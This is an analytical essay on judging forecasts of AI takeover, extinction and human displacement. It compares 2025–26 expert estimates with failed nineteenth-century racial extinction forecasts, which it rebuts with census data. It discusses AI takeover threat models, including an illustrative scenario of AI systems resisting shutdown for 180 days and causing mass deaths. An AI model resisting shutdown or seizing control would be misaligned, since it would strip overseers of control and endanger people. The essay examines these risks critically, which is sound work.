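# Evaluating Confident Forecasts That AI Will Take Over or Displace Humanity

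## What a confident forecast of takeover or displacement claims

Some researchers and writers predict that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will take power from humans or replace them, and a few regard this as close to certain. Nineteenth-century authors made predictions of a similar form about human peoples, claiming that some were bound to give way to others, and often presented this as a law of nature. Some prominent scientists and executives are confident that AI will not take over or replace humans, and give the danger no chance at all. To assess any such forecast, a reader first needs to know which outcome it concerns, how probable the forecaster thinks it is, by what date, and on what condition. Public statements from 2025 and 2026 often leave out one or two of these.

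### Outcomes that speakers run together

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define. Everyone dies, "like the last human drawing the last breath", as Nate Soares put it in a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity's future against human wishes, and may or may not then kill everyone. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. In gradual replacement, AI systems come to fill human roles in the economy, politics and social life, one after another, without seizing power. This is a case of displacement, the general term for one group or species losing its numbers, territory or control to another, whether by force or gradually.

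One of these outcomes can happen without the others. A terrorist group that used AI to design a plague could cause extinction without an AI takeover, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes humans weaponising AI from humans losing control of it. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* summarises a scenario of the first kind from the research organisation RAND, in which AI helps design a bioweapon but humans oversee and carry out the attack. Gradual replacement could end in disempowerment even if nobody resisted, because people may willingly hand over each role to a machine that does it better or more cheaply.

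The labels used for these forecasts are also confusing. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into schools. Their "extinction doctrine" covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, whether through a sudden hostile takeover by a single system or a slow ceding of control. Their "replacement doctrine" is much milder than its name suggests. It predicts that AI will do some or most of the tasks humans now do, while humans carry on at least as owners of capital and as consumers. The "dominance doctrine" predicts that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower every rival, which could mean that a government takes over the world rather than AI.

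### Probability, conditional probability and base rates

A probability in this debate expresses a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something, because nobody can repeat the next decade many times and count how often humanity goes extinct. Bets can define this precisely. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and nine white ones, and a person wins a prize for drawing the red ball blind. If they would be equally happy to win the same prize if it rains tomorrow, they give rain a probability of 10%.

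Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has attacked as unscientific the estimate of human extinction risk given by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. As Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) points out, Hinton's figure is his own assessment of an uncertain risk, and no scientific test has established it. Huang is right about the lack of scientific proof, but the same objection applies to his own figure of zero.

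A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true if another is. Suppose 20 mornings out of 100 are cloudy, and rain follows on 15 of those 20. The probability of rain given a cloudy morning is 15/20, or 75%. The probability that a random morning is cloudy and followed by rain is only 15/100, or 15%.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 8 of the last 200 ships on a route arrived late, the base rate of lateness is 4%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next ship should start from that figure. With AI, it is hard to choose the comparable cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Hinton often stresses that humans have never built machines that might soon be smarter than themselves. A forecaster could use earlier technologies, earlier prophecies of doom or earlier encounters between unequal peoples, and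 there is no reason to expect the same rate from all three.

### "It will happen", "it will happen if", and "p by year y"

"AI will take over" is an unconditional prediction with no date and no allowance for doubt. "AI will take over if anyone builds superintelligence" is a conditional forecast. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and the forecast leaves open whether anyone will build one. "There is a 10% chance that AI will take over by 2036" gives a probability and a deadline.

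The conditional and unconditional forms are linked by a simple sum. Write T for takeover and S for someone building superintelligence:

P(T) = P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given not S) × P(not S)

A forecaster might think takeover is 95% likely if someone builds superintelligence and impossible otherwise, and that there is a 40% chance someone builds it. Her unconditional probability of takeover is then 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. A colleague who puts the chance of someone building it at 90%, but otherwise agrees with her, gets about 86%.

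Speakers switch between the forms, sometimes in the same answer. A reporter asked Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, whether he doubted that the current path leads to superintelligence. He replied that it was "going to happen", and then that it would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it", according to Scripps News. The second statement makes an outcome that had sounded inevitable depend on human choice. Larsen was also talking about the arrival of superintelligence, which is the condition in many extinction forecasts, not the extinction itself. In the same report, Soares called extinction "the most likely outcome", which doesn't specify a probability. If three possible outcomes have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the most likely one will probably not happen.

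### Determinism and high confidence

Determinism is the view that past events allow only one possible future. People hold versions of it about history and about technology, and the technological version says that a society's machines determine its social structure and values. A deterministic forecast predicts that an outcome will happen whatever people do, or that it will happen with near certainty once a stated condition is met. Confidence, by contrast, describes the forecaster's state of mind.

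A forecast of 99% need not be deterministic. A player who intends to roll a die 26 times has a 99% chance of at least one six, but no single roll has to come up six, and she is free to stop early. If she stops after three rolls, her chance is only 42%. Someone could likewise give AI takeover a 99% chance because he expects companies to keep taking a risk they are free to stop taking.

An outcome can also be fixed while observers remain uncertain about it. A coin that has landed under a cup already shows heads or tails, but a sensible observer who can't see it gives heads a 50% probability. So a high probability does not show whether the forecaster thinks people can still change the outcome. To learn that, a reader has to ask what probability the forecaster would give if people acted differently.

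### The public claims of 2025 and 2026

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the strongest claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* presents it as a conditional claim that everyone dies if labs build superhuman AI with present methods. The claim doesn't include a year. It implies that extinction is certain if labs build such AI this way, but not that they will inevitably build it. Yudkowsky therefore campaigns for a hard stop on training superhuman systems, which he would have no reason to do if he thought the outcome was fixed whatever people did.

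Most of the other numbers date from September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend), publicly backed him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. When the BBC asked Hinton about that prediction, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be "very foolish", but also that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

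Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate on 3 October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He says the figure is not precise and reflects basic, unresolved disputes about AI's future.

The dismissals are just as varied. Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) denies extinction by the same date but grants that AI carries many real risks. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini,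 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he called AI taking over the world science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

| Who | When | Outcome | Probability | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies | Near certain | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods; no date |
| Hinton | 2025 | AI takes control | 10–20% | None |
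| Hubinger | September 2026 | Everyone dies | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Everyone dies | 10% "not unreasonable" | Within ten years |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies | About 50% | None for the deaths |
| Huang | September 2026 | End of the world | 0% | By 2030 |
| Marcus | September 2026 | Everyone dies | Will not happen | By 2030 |
| LeCun | October 2026 | AI rules the world | Science fiction | None |

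### Which claims compete with each other

Hubinger's figure and Hinton's of September 2026 are comparable because they concern the same outcome over the same ten years. But they are not independent estimates, because the presenter supplied the 10% figure and Hinton only declined to call it unreasonable, which is weaker than arriving at it himself.

Hinton's other figures cover different outcomes and periods. In 2025 he gave a 10–20% chance of AI taking control, with no date, and called it a "wild guess", Fortune reported. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, and warned that such numbers are "gut feelings". By October 2026 he was giving a 10–20% chance of extinction over the coming decades, and insisting that he was conveying the seriousness of a danger and not predicting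 anything, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He gave the same range for takeover and extinction, so either he expects nearly every takeover to end in extinction or the numbers are too rough to distinguish the two. His own descriptions of the numbers favour the second explanation.

Huang's and Hubinger's deadlines are about six years apart, so they may disagree less than they seem to. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over the decade, only a little over 4% falls before the end of 2030. He could also consistently put almost all of it later, in which case he and Huang would barely disagree about 2030. Deadlines can also change when forecasts are reported. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the 10% a 2030 deadline, which fits Coxon's "end of the decade" but not Hubinger's ten years.

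Irving's 50% may be closer to the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks, because his number is unconditional and theirs assumes that superintelligence is built. Someone who agrees with their book could reach 50% by thinking there is an even chance that superintelligence is built and a 99% chance that it kills everyone if it is. Someone who rejects the book could also reach 50%, by being sure that superintelligence will be built and giving humanity an even chance of surviving it. Irving also doesn't give a date for the deaths. The "two to 10 years" in his essay is the period in which he thinks human actions will settle the outcome.

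International Business Times Australia nonetheless describes four forecasts as different numbers on "the same claim": Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Yudkowsky's near certainty, and a 10–25% range from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's range is for civilisational catastrophe, which many people could survive, and Yudkowsky's near certainty is conditional. Averaging the four numbers would therefore be meaningless, although all four forecasters worry about where AI development is heading.

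LeCun's position is hard to place on any scale because "zero concerns" describes his attitude. In Seoul he argued more specifically that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and that, since AI improves gradually in many fields, no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and rule. Hubinger agrees about present chatbots and calls their extinction risk low. LeCun's argument against sudden takeover does not address whether AI could gradually replace humanity.

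### Rewriting a vague claim

Paul Christiano, a long-established AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Nobody could score this. "Meaningful" might stand for 2% or 40%, the near term has no end date, and no observer can establish by any deadline that a loss of control is irreversible. A version that could be scored might run as follows, with invented numbers that are not Christiano's:

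> There is a 5% probability that, before 1 January 2029, AI systems will keep operating for 180 days in a row despite efforts by their developer and at least one national government to shut them down, and will cause more than 100,000 deaths in that time. Three judges, whom supporters and critics of the forecast choose in advance, will decide by majority whether this happened.

The threshold is deliberately set well below extinction, because nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that came true. The rewrite also partly meets the standard set by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who told CNN that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A 5% forecast is not disproved if nothing of the kind happens before 2029, and only a run of such forecasts would show whether their author's percentages deserve trust. The wording also has a drawback, because the judges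 would have to record that the event had not happened if AI systems took control without killing anyone, or so smoothly that no government tried to switch them off.

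## Past forecasts that one people would displace another

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI in 2036, but later population counts show how older forecasts that one people would displace another turned out. The famous failures are a poor sample for estimating how often such forecasts fail, because nobody kept a list of the forgotten ones. However, they do show how capable people with real data went wrong.

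### Darwin's prediction

Charles Darwin made the best-known prediction of this kind in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that the civilised races would "almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races throughout the world", at a time not very distant "as measured by centuries". He was explaining why the gap between humans and apes is so wide. He thought the intermediate forms had died out, and he expected the gap to widen once the "savage" races and the great apes had gone too. He did not recommend this extermination, and he gave no population figures in that passage to support his prediction.

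Darwin gave his reasons in a later chapter, on the extinction of races. He wrote that stronger tribes take land and food from weaker ones, newcomers bring diseases, and a sudden change in habits damages health and fertility. He also reported that Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, compared their future with that of the native rat, which the European rat had almost wiped out.

The prediction is hard to score because "savage" has no clear definition and Darwin didn't say how many centuries it would take. But he did name two peoples, "the negro or Australian", as nearest to the apes. Africa now has about 1.5 billion people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population at about 984,000 in 2021, after a collapse that was well under way when Darwin wrote. Settlers were destroying whole communities in his time, as he recognized, but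 he was wrong to think that this would almost certainly continue until nobody was left.

### Hoffman's mortality tables

A quarter of a century later, Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, tried to prove with numbers that Black Americans would gradually become extinct. The American Economic Association published his book, *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, in 1896. Hoffman claimed that he had no personal bias because he was German by birth, and that readers could draw their own conclusions from his tables.

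He began with census figures, in which the Black population of the United States grew by 13.51% between 1880 and 1890 and the white population by 26.68%. He then compared death rates in ten southern cities from 1890 to 1894, where about 33 of every 1,000 Black residents died each year, against about 20 of every 1,000 white residents. Infant deaths accounted for much of the difference, and he also put great weight on tuberculosis.

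Hoffman then looked for a cause. He believed that slaves had been healthy at emancipation, but by his figures Black Americans had since become sicker, despite gaining schools, churches and charitable help. He concluded that living conditions could not be the cause and attributed the decline to "race and heredity". In support, he cited Civil War measurements in which Black recruits had smaller lungs than white recruits.

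Finally, Hoffman appealed to a general law. He argued that Māori, Hawaiians and American Indians were all dwindling beside white settlers because they lacked inherited qualities that white people had. He expected Black Americans to follow them once births fell below deaths, and called their gradual extinction "only a question of time".

The book's final paragraph forecasts extinction unless there was a fundamental change, by which Hoffman meant stricter sexual morality, more thrift, no mixing with white people and no more direct help from them. He doubted that this condition would be met. The forecast gave readers a reason to stop helping. It was also useful to insurers. *Race traits and tendencies of the American Negro*, an entry in a historical bibliography, notes that companies needed to justify the higher premiums they charged African Americans. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note in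 a medical journal, reports that Hoffman later used similar figures to argue that equal rates would be "the height of folly". An interested party can still have accurate data, and most of his death rates were probably about right for the cities he studied.

By Hoffman's own count, his ten-city table covered only about 416,000 of 7.5 million Black people, or under 6%. He asserted that Black death rates were also higher than white ones in the countryside, but he had no comparable figures for it. A population shrinks only if deaths exceed births or people leave, and Hoffman admitted that reliable birth rates were almost entirely lacking. The Alabama returns he printed showed two births for every death among Black people and three among white people, so both populations were growing, though the white one was growing faster.

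He supported his case with northern records in which deaths did exceed births. In Boston, officials had registered 304 Black births and 500 deaths over seven years around 1860, and the city registrar had concluded that the race seemed doomed there. However, few Black Americans lived in the North, and those who did were often recent arrivals in poor districts. No one could infer from their records what would happen to the millions in the rural South.

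In the early 1880s, E. W. Gilliam predicted in *Popular Science Monthly* that Black people would outnumber white people in every southern state within 70 or 80 years. He assumed growth of 3.5% a year, which doubles a population in 20 years, and expected 12 million Black southerners by 1900. Hoffman pointed out that Gilliam had considered births and ignored deaths, but he then made the opposite mistake by basing his own forecast on deaths, with hardly any information about births.

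### The replies of Miller and Du Bois

Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University in Washington, answered within a year. In *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (Miller, 1897), he began with the census. Black population growth had declined slowly over 70 years, from about 30% a decade to 22%, then appeared to drop to 13.5% in a single decade of peace and prosperity. Miller thought such a sharp drop more likely came from a bad count than from a sudden loss of fertility, and he cited a senator who believed the census had missed 240,000 people in Alabama alone. Hoffman trusted the count because the distribution of ages looked right, but it can look right even when census takers miss whole households.

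Miller next objected that Hoffman had compared a population with almost no immigration to one with a great deal. The white population had grown by about 11.6 million in the decade, and nearly 5.8 million of those were immigrants. Without them, white growth falls to 13.35%, slightly below the Black figure. This was a good answer to the national comparison, but it doesn't fully answer the southern one, because Hoffman had also found that white southerners increased by 23.91% and Black southerners by 13.24%, in a region where few immigrants settled. Still, a group that grows more slowly than another only becomes a smaller share of the population and does not die out.

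Miller also cited birth rates from John Shaw Billings, the leading authority on American vital statistics. Billings had found that Black women aged 15 to 49 had 164 children a year per 1,000 women, compared with 127 for white women. If women of those ages made up about a quarter of the Black population, that comes to roughly 41 births per 1,000 people. Hoffman's death rate for the cities was 33 per 1,000. So even if rural death rates had been as high as those in the cities, the Black population would have kept growing.

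On deaths, Miller looked for better comparison groups:

- **European cities.** In 1880 the death rate was 33.4 per 1,000 in Munich and 31.6 in Breslau, close to the 32.8 of Black residents in Baltimore. Nobody expected the Germans to become extinct.
- **White southerners before the Civil War.** White residents of New Orleans had died at a rate of 59.6 per 1,000 between 1849 and 1860. The Black rate there in the early 1890s was 39.4. Yellow fever epidemics had pushed up the earlier figure, so it exaggerates the normal danger, but those white residents had also been living in unhealthy conditions that later improved.
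- **The same cities over time.** In Atlanta, Baltimore, Charleston, Memphis and Richmond, the Black death rate was lower in 1890–95 than in 1880–85. The fall was large in Memphis, from 43 to 21, and small in Charleston, from 44 to 41.
- **Soldiers.** Black soldiers in the US Army had a death rate of 5.03 per 1,000 in 1895, lower than that of white soldiers. Tuberculosis had also become less common among them than among white troops.

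The soldiers were the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because men of both races were of similar ages, had passed the same medical examination, and had the same food and work. If Black people had inherited weak lungs, the weakness should have appeared among soldiers too. This evidence is limited because the army had only about 2,000 Black soldiers, so a rate of 5 per 1,000 means about ten deaths a year, and because the medical examination might have kept out men with weak lungs.

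Some of Miller's other comparisons were worse. He noted that the 1880 census gave a death rate of 12.9 per 1,000 for Mississippi and 18.6 for Massachusetts, and took this as a sign that Black people in the countryside did not have an unusually high death rate. But Massachusetts had a long-established system for registering deaths and Mississippi had none, so unrecorded deaths probably explain much of the gap.

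His best argument against heredity was about timing. Hoffman and doctors of the period thought tuberculosis had been rare among slaves and had spread after emancipation. If so, an inherited trait would have had no effect for two centuries and then caused disease within thirty years. A move from open fields and draughty cabins to crowded city tenements explained the change more easily. The belief that slaves had been healthy also rested mostly on recollection. The economic historian Richard Steckel later found that enslaved children died at about twice the rate of white children. If health under slavery was poor, Hoffman had no clear decline to explain.

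Miller also pointed out that Hoffman had made an exception to save his theory. Insurance studies had found that people who were heavy for their height were less likely to get tuberculosis, and Black men were heavier for their height than white men. Hoffman responded that a physiological law might hold for one race and not another, yet he applied the same standards of lung capacity to both. Miller gave the claim of low vitality the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

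W. E. B. Du Bois, who became the leading Black sociologist of his time, also reviewed the book in 1897, in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, under the title *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. Two years later he published *The Philadelphia Negro*, for which he went from house to house in the city's Seventh Ward. According to *Poverty, Racism, and the Public Health Crisis in America*, he found that economic conditions, sanitation and education, not innate traits, explained the difference in mortality between the races in Philadelphia.

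Some doctors had already read the figures in a similar way. In 1886, *The Negro, from a Medical Standpoint* summarised an article by P. Tipton, a doctor in Selma, Alabama, who also warned of extinction unless sanitary conditions improved. Tipton claimed that Black deaths already exceeded births, which is hard to reconcile with the Black population's growth of over 13% that decade. *The Decadence of the Negro*, a medical note from April 1897, accepted that Black death rates in large southern cities were nearly double the white ones, and attributed the difference to poverty, overcrowding and the move to the towns.

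### The later census counts

Hoffman made two predictions precise enough to check. In a table in the book, he estimated that the Black population would be 8,458,952 in 1900. The census counted 8,833,994, so his estimate was only 4% too low, far closer than Gilliam's. In a separate work, quoted by Miller, Hoffman thought it "very probable" that the next thirty years would be the last to show any increase. He had begun publishing on the subject in 1892, so those thirty years had ended by the late 1920s.

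| Census | Black population of the US | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 6,580,793 | 22% |
| 1890 | 7,470,040 | 14% |
| 1900 | 8,833,994 | 18% |
| 1910 | 9,827,763 | 11% |
| 1920 | 10,463,131 | 6% |
| 1930 | 11,891,143 | 14% |
| 1940 | 12,865,518 | 8% |

The growth figure for 1880 uses a corrected count for 1870. No census since then has shown a decrease. The 2020 census counted 41.1 million people who gave Black as their only race, and 46.9 million including those who also gave another race.

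The rebound to 18% in the 1890s supports Miller's suspicion of the 1890 count. Growth at a steady rate from 1880 to 1900 would have put the Black population at about 7.62 million in 1890, 155,000 more than the census found. An undercount of 2% would therefore have been enough to create the sudden drop that Hoffman took as the start of a decline.

Gilliam's alarm had come from a similar error in the other direction. The 1870 census missed so many Black southerners that their growth by 1880 appeared to be 35%, when it was really about 22%. Miller joked that public opinion swung with each census, from expecting Black Americans to be exterminated in 1870, to fearing they would take over the country in 1880, to expecting their extinction again in 1890.

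Hoffman was right that the Black share of the US population would fall, though the fall was temporary. It went from 11.9% in 1890 to 9.7% in 1930, mainly because of European immigration, and later recovered to over 12%. He was also right that Black Americans died younger. According to official life tables, life expectancy in 1900 was about 33 years for Black Americans and 48 for white Americans. By 2019 the figures were about 75 and 79. The gap shrank from 15 years to 4 in little more than a century, so it can't have been mainly hereditary.

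Not everyone at the time saw that the forecast had failed. *Selections and Abstracts*, a medical digest with hospital data up to 1902, repeated it with new tables. The Black death rate was 2.6 times the white rate at ages 15 to 24, but only 1.26 times the white rate over age 65. The digest presented this as proof that people born in freedom were weaker than those who had grown up in slavery. But a table for a single period can't separate the effect of a person's generation from the effect of age. Few young white people died, so tuberculosis deaths among young Black adults raised the ratio considerably.

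### Māori, Hawaiians and American Indians

Hoffman based his general law on other peoples whose numbers had collapsed. The demographer Ian Pool estimates that there were about 100,000 Māori when James Cook arrived in 1769. A government count in 1857–58 found about 56,000, and the census of 1896 about 42,000. Many colonists thought Māori were certain to die out. In 1881 Alfred Newman, a doctor and later a member of parliament, published a paper on the causes of Māori extinction, which he saw little reason to regret. Hoffman expected most of them to be gone within another half century.

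Hoffman considered Māori a decisive case because New Zealand had fertile land and a healthy climate, and white settlers there lived long lives. He reasoned that if Māori were dying in such a place, race must be the cause. But Māori did not live under the same conditions as the settlers. They had faced unfamiliar diseases, wars fought with imported muskets, further wars against the colonial government, and the loss of most of their land. Archibald Hamilton, one of the writers Hoffman quotes, had referred in 1869 to "chronic hostilities" and hoped that peace would give Māori a fair chance.

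The Māori population reached its low point in the same decade as Hoffman's book. Survivors had more resistance to the new diseases, birth rates stayed high, and from about 1900 Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare led campaigns for better sanitation. A straight line through the counts of 1858 and 1896 reaches zero around 2010. The 2013 census counted 598,605 Māori, and the 2023 census counted 887,493. Part of the increase reflects a change in definition, since people now choose their own ethnicity and can give more than one. That change can't explain all of the increase, because by 1945, long before it, there were already nearly 99,000 Māori, more than twice as many as when Hoffman wrote.

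The Hawaiian population had fallen to less than a quarter of its former size, and Hoffman expected it to die out completely in a few years. In 2020, about 680,000 people in the United States identified as Native Hawaiian, most of whom also identified with another group.

His figures for American Indians fit his theory least well. He compared tribes that had little contact with white people, whose total population stayed at about 6,200 between 1882 and 1895, with tribes in close contact, whose population fell from 12,064 to 6,889. He attributed the difference to sexual morality and venereal disease. But he regarded all of these people as one race, so race could not explain why one group shrank and the other did not. One of the tribes he called chaste, at Cheyenne River, had also lost a fifth of its members. He left out the collapse of the buffalo herds, after which hundreds of people in Montana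 starved.

### Where catastrophes did happen

Some of these collapses were severe, even though recoveries followed. The collapses had particular causes, often several at once, and people had deliberately set some of them in motion.

In California, the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) also documents at least 9,000 killings by settlers, militias and soldiers. The state and federal governments paid for many of the expeditions. In Tasmania, violence and disease reduced several thousand Aboriginal people to a few hundred within about thirty years of British settlement in 1803. Nineteenth-century writers declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct, but families of mixed descent survived, and about 30,000 people in the state now identify as Aboriginal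 or Torres Strait Islander.

In 1904, the German general Lothar von Trotha ordered the destruction of the Herero in what is now Namibia. His troops drove them into the desert and put the survivors in camps. A common estimate is that around 65,000 of 80,000 Herero died. The conquerors were not always European. Two Māori tribes invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835 and killed or enslaved the Moriori who lived there. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to about 100 in under thirty years.

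Introduced diseases often caused many of the deaths, as they had after the Spanish and Portuguese conquests in the Americas. A forecaster who predicted disaster for any of these peoples would have been right, but to predict it well she would have needed to know about the diseases, the weapons, the demand for land and the orders given to soldiers. Belief in a supposed inherited lack of vitality would not have helped her, and would have led her to expect extinction where the survivors later recovered.

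### Forecasts in the opposite direction

While Hoffman predicted that white people would outlast everyone else, other writers predicted the reverse. Charles Pearson, an English historian and former minister of education in the Australian colony of Victoria, published *National Life and Character* in 1893. He thought the climate would always prevent white people from settling the tropics in large numbers. He expected the peoples who already lived there to multiply under the peace that colonial rule had brought, adopt European industry, and become independent. Europeans would then find themselves "elbowed and hustled, and perhaps even thrust aside".

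Hoffman was sure that the climate was no obstacle. He showed that deaths among British soldiers in Madras had fallen from 68 per 1,000 in the first decade of the century to 15 in the 1880s. He also recalled a British officer who in 1847 had called it impossible for Europeans to maintain their numbers in Algeria, where their births had since come to outnumber their deaths. He treated these falling death rates as proof of white vitality, but he did not allow that high Black death rates might fall in the same way. Algeria did not turn out as he expected either. Most of its Europeans, some 800,000 people, left in 1962 when the country won its independence, for reasons unrelated to their birth rate.

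Pearson's political forecast was largely correct. Most of Asia and Africa became independent, and China became an industrial power. But people can take back the government of their own country without displacing Europeans from Europe, so his forecast of displacement does not follow from the part that came true.

In *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* (1920), the American writer Lothrop Stoddard claimed that white populations tended to double in 80 years, "yellow" and "brown" ones in 60, and Black ones in 40. He counted 550 million white people in a world population of 1.7 billion, and argued that the others would overflow into white countries unless those countries kept them out. Within a generation, confident authors had gone from predicting that Black people would die out to claiming that they were growing faster than everyone else.

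Stoddard's doubling times imply a world population of a little over 4 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and most of the extra growth was in Asia and Africa, so he had underestimated the growth. But the great majority of people there stayed in their own regions, and birth rates later fell steeply in much of Asia. A doubling time describes a trend, and the philosopher Karl Popper later warned against treating trends as laws. Stoddard also assumed that growing populations must lead to conquest or mass settlement abroad, and he had much less evidence for that than for the growth.

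### Projections that state their assumptions

Claims of inevitable displacement still circulate. The French writer Renaud Camus popularised the phrase "great replacement" in a 2011 book claiming that immigrants, largely Muslims from Africa and the Middle East, are replacing the peoples of Europe with the help of European elites. *Europe's Growing Muslim Population* (2017), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and demographic organisation, treats part of the same subject very differently.

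Pew estimated that 25.8 million Muslims lived in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland in 2016, or 4.9% of the population. It then calculated the share in 2050 under three assumptions about migration.

| Migration after mid-2016 | Muslim share in 2050 |
|---|---|
| None at all | 7.4% |
| Regular migration continues, but no more refugees arrive | 11.2% |
| Regular migration continues, and refugees keep arriving at the record rate of 2014–16 | 14.0% |

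The Muslim share of Europe's population rises in Pew's projections even without migration, because Muslims in Europe were on average 13 years younger than other Europeans and had about one more child per woman. The rest of the increase depends on policy and on events outside Europe. Pew described its figures as what could happen under different circumstances, and did not claim to know which path Europe would take. The assumption behind the highest projection soon looked doubtful, since first-time asylum applications in the EU fell by nearly half between 2016 and 2017.

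These projections can't refute everything that believers in replacement say. Camus is mainly concerned with ancestry and culture, while Pew counted religion. Some places also differ greatly from the European average, with Sweden reaching about 31% Muslim in the highest scenario. The projections could be wrong if birth rates or migration change more than Pew allowed for, but readers could then identify which assumption failed, and other forecasters can substitute their own numbers. Pew's highest scenario assumes record refugee arrivals every year until 2050 and still leaves 86% of Europe's population non-Muslim, so someone who thinks a Muslim majority is inevitable would have to assume far more migration or a much later date.

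## Features that separate evidence-based forecasts from pseudo-scientific determinism

Both Hoffman and Pew's demographers projected populations from official statistics, so real data alone do not make a forecast trustworthy. The twentieth-century thinkers Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Imre Lakatos examined what else a forecaster needs. Popper and Lakatos used Marxism as an example, but the arguments of all three apply to any claim that history has already determined which group will win.

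### Popper on laws and trends

Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict the future. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

His main complaint was that historicists mistake trends for laws. A law links a condition to a result wherever the condition holds, but a law alone is not enough to predict a particular event. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a thread. Suppose every thread of a certain type breaks under more than one pound, and someone hangs two pounds on one. Deducing that this thread will break requires both the law and the fact that it is holding two pounds.

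A trend is only what happened in one place over one period, such as the fall in the Māori population between 1858 and 1896. It continues only while the conditions behind it last. Marx described a tendency for machinery and other means of production to accumulate, but Popper argued that this would hardly continue in a population that was shrinking fast. He thought historicists missed such possibilities because they couldn't imagine their favourite trend ending, and he advised researchers to keep looking for conditions that would end it.

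Someone who extrapolates recent growth in AI capability can follow this advice by asking what would happen if electricity ran short, investors stopped paying for larger data centres, governments restricted training, or larger systems stopped giving better results. Even if they conclude that the trend would survive all four, their forecast is better than one that only extends a line on a chart.

The further ahead a forecaster extends a trend, the more likely it is that some condition it depends on will change, as Jordan argued in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963). If a necessary condition has a 3% chance of failing each year, the trend has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty. Jordan added that forecasters rarely know all the conditions, so in practice they can't calculate these odds with much confidence.

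### Prophecy and future knowledge

Popper also distinguished conditional predictions, which he considered typical of science, from unconditional prophecies. Astronomers do make such prophecies, for example that a total solar eclipse will cross the United States on 12 August 2045. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought they could do this only because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive in this way, so being able to predict eclipses gives no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

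"AI will take over" is a prophecy in this sense. Adding "if anyone builds superintelligence" makes it a conditional prediction, but the forecaster still needs good grounds for thinking that superintelligence would lead to a takeover, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

Popper's most ambitious argument was that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* quotes his claim to have shown this "for strictly logical reasons". He reasoned that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it.

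The argument is a problem for both sides of the AI debate, because both rely on guesses about future knowledge. People who are certain that AI will take over assume that researchers will learn how to build superintelligence but not learn in time how to control it. People who are certain that it never will usually assume that researchers won't learn to build it, or that they will learn to control it.

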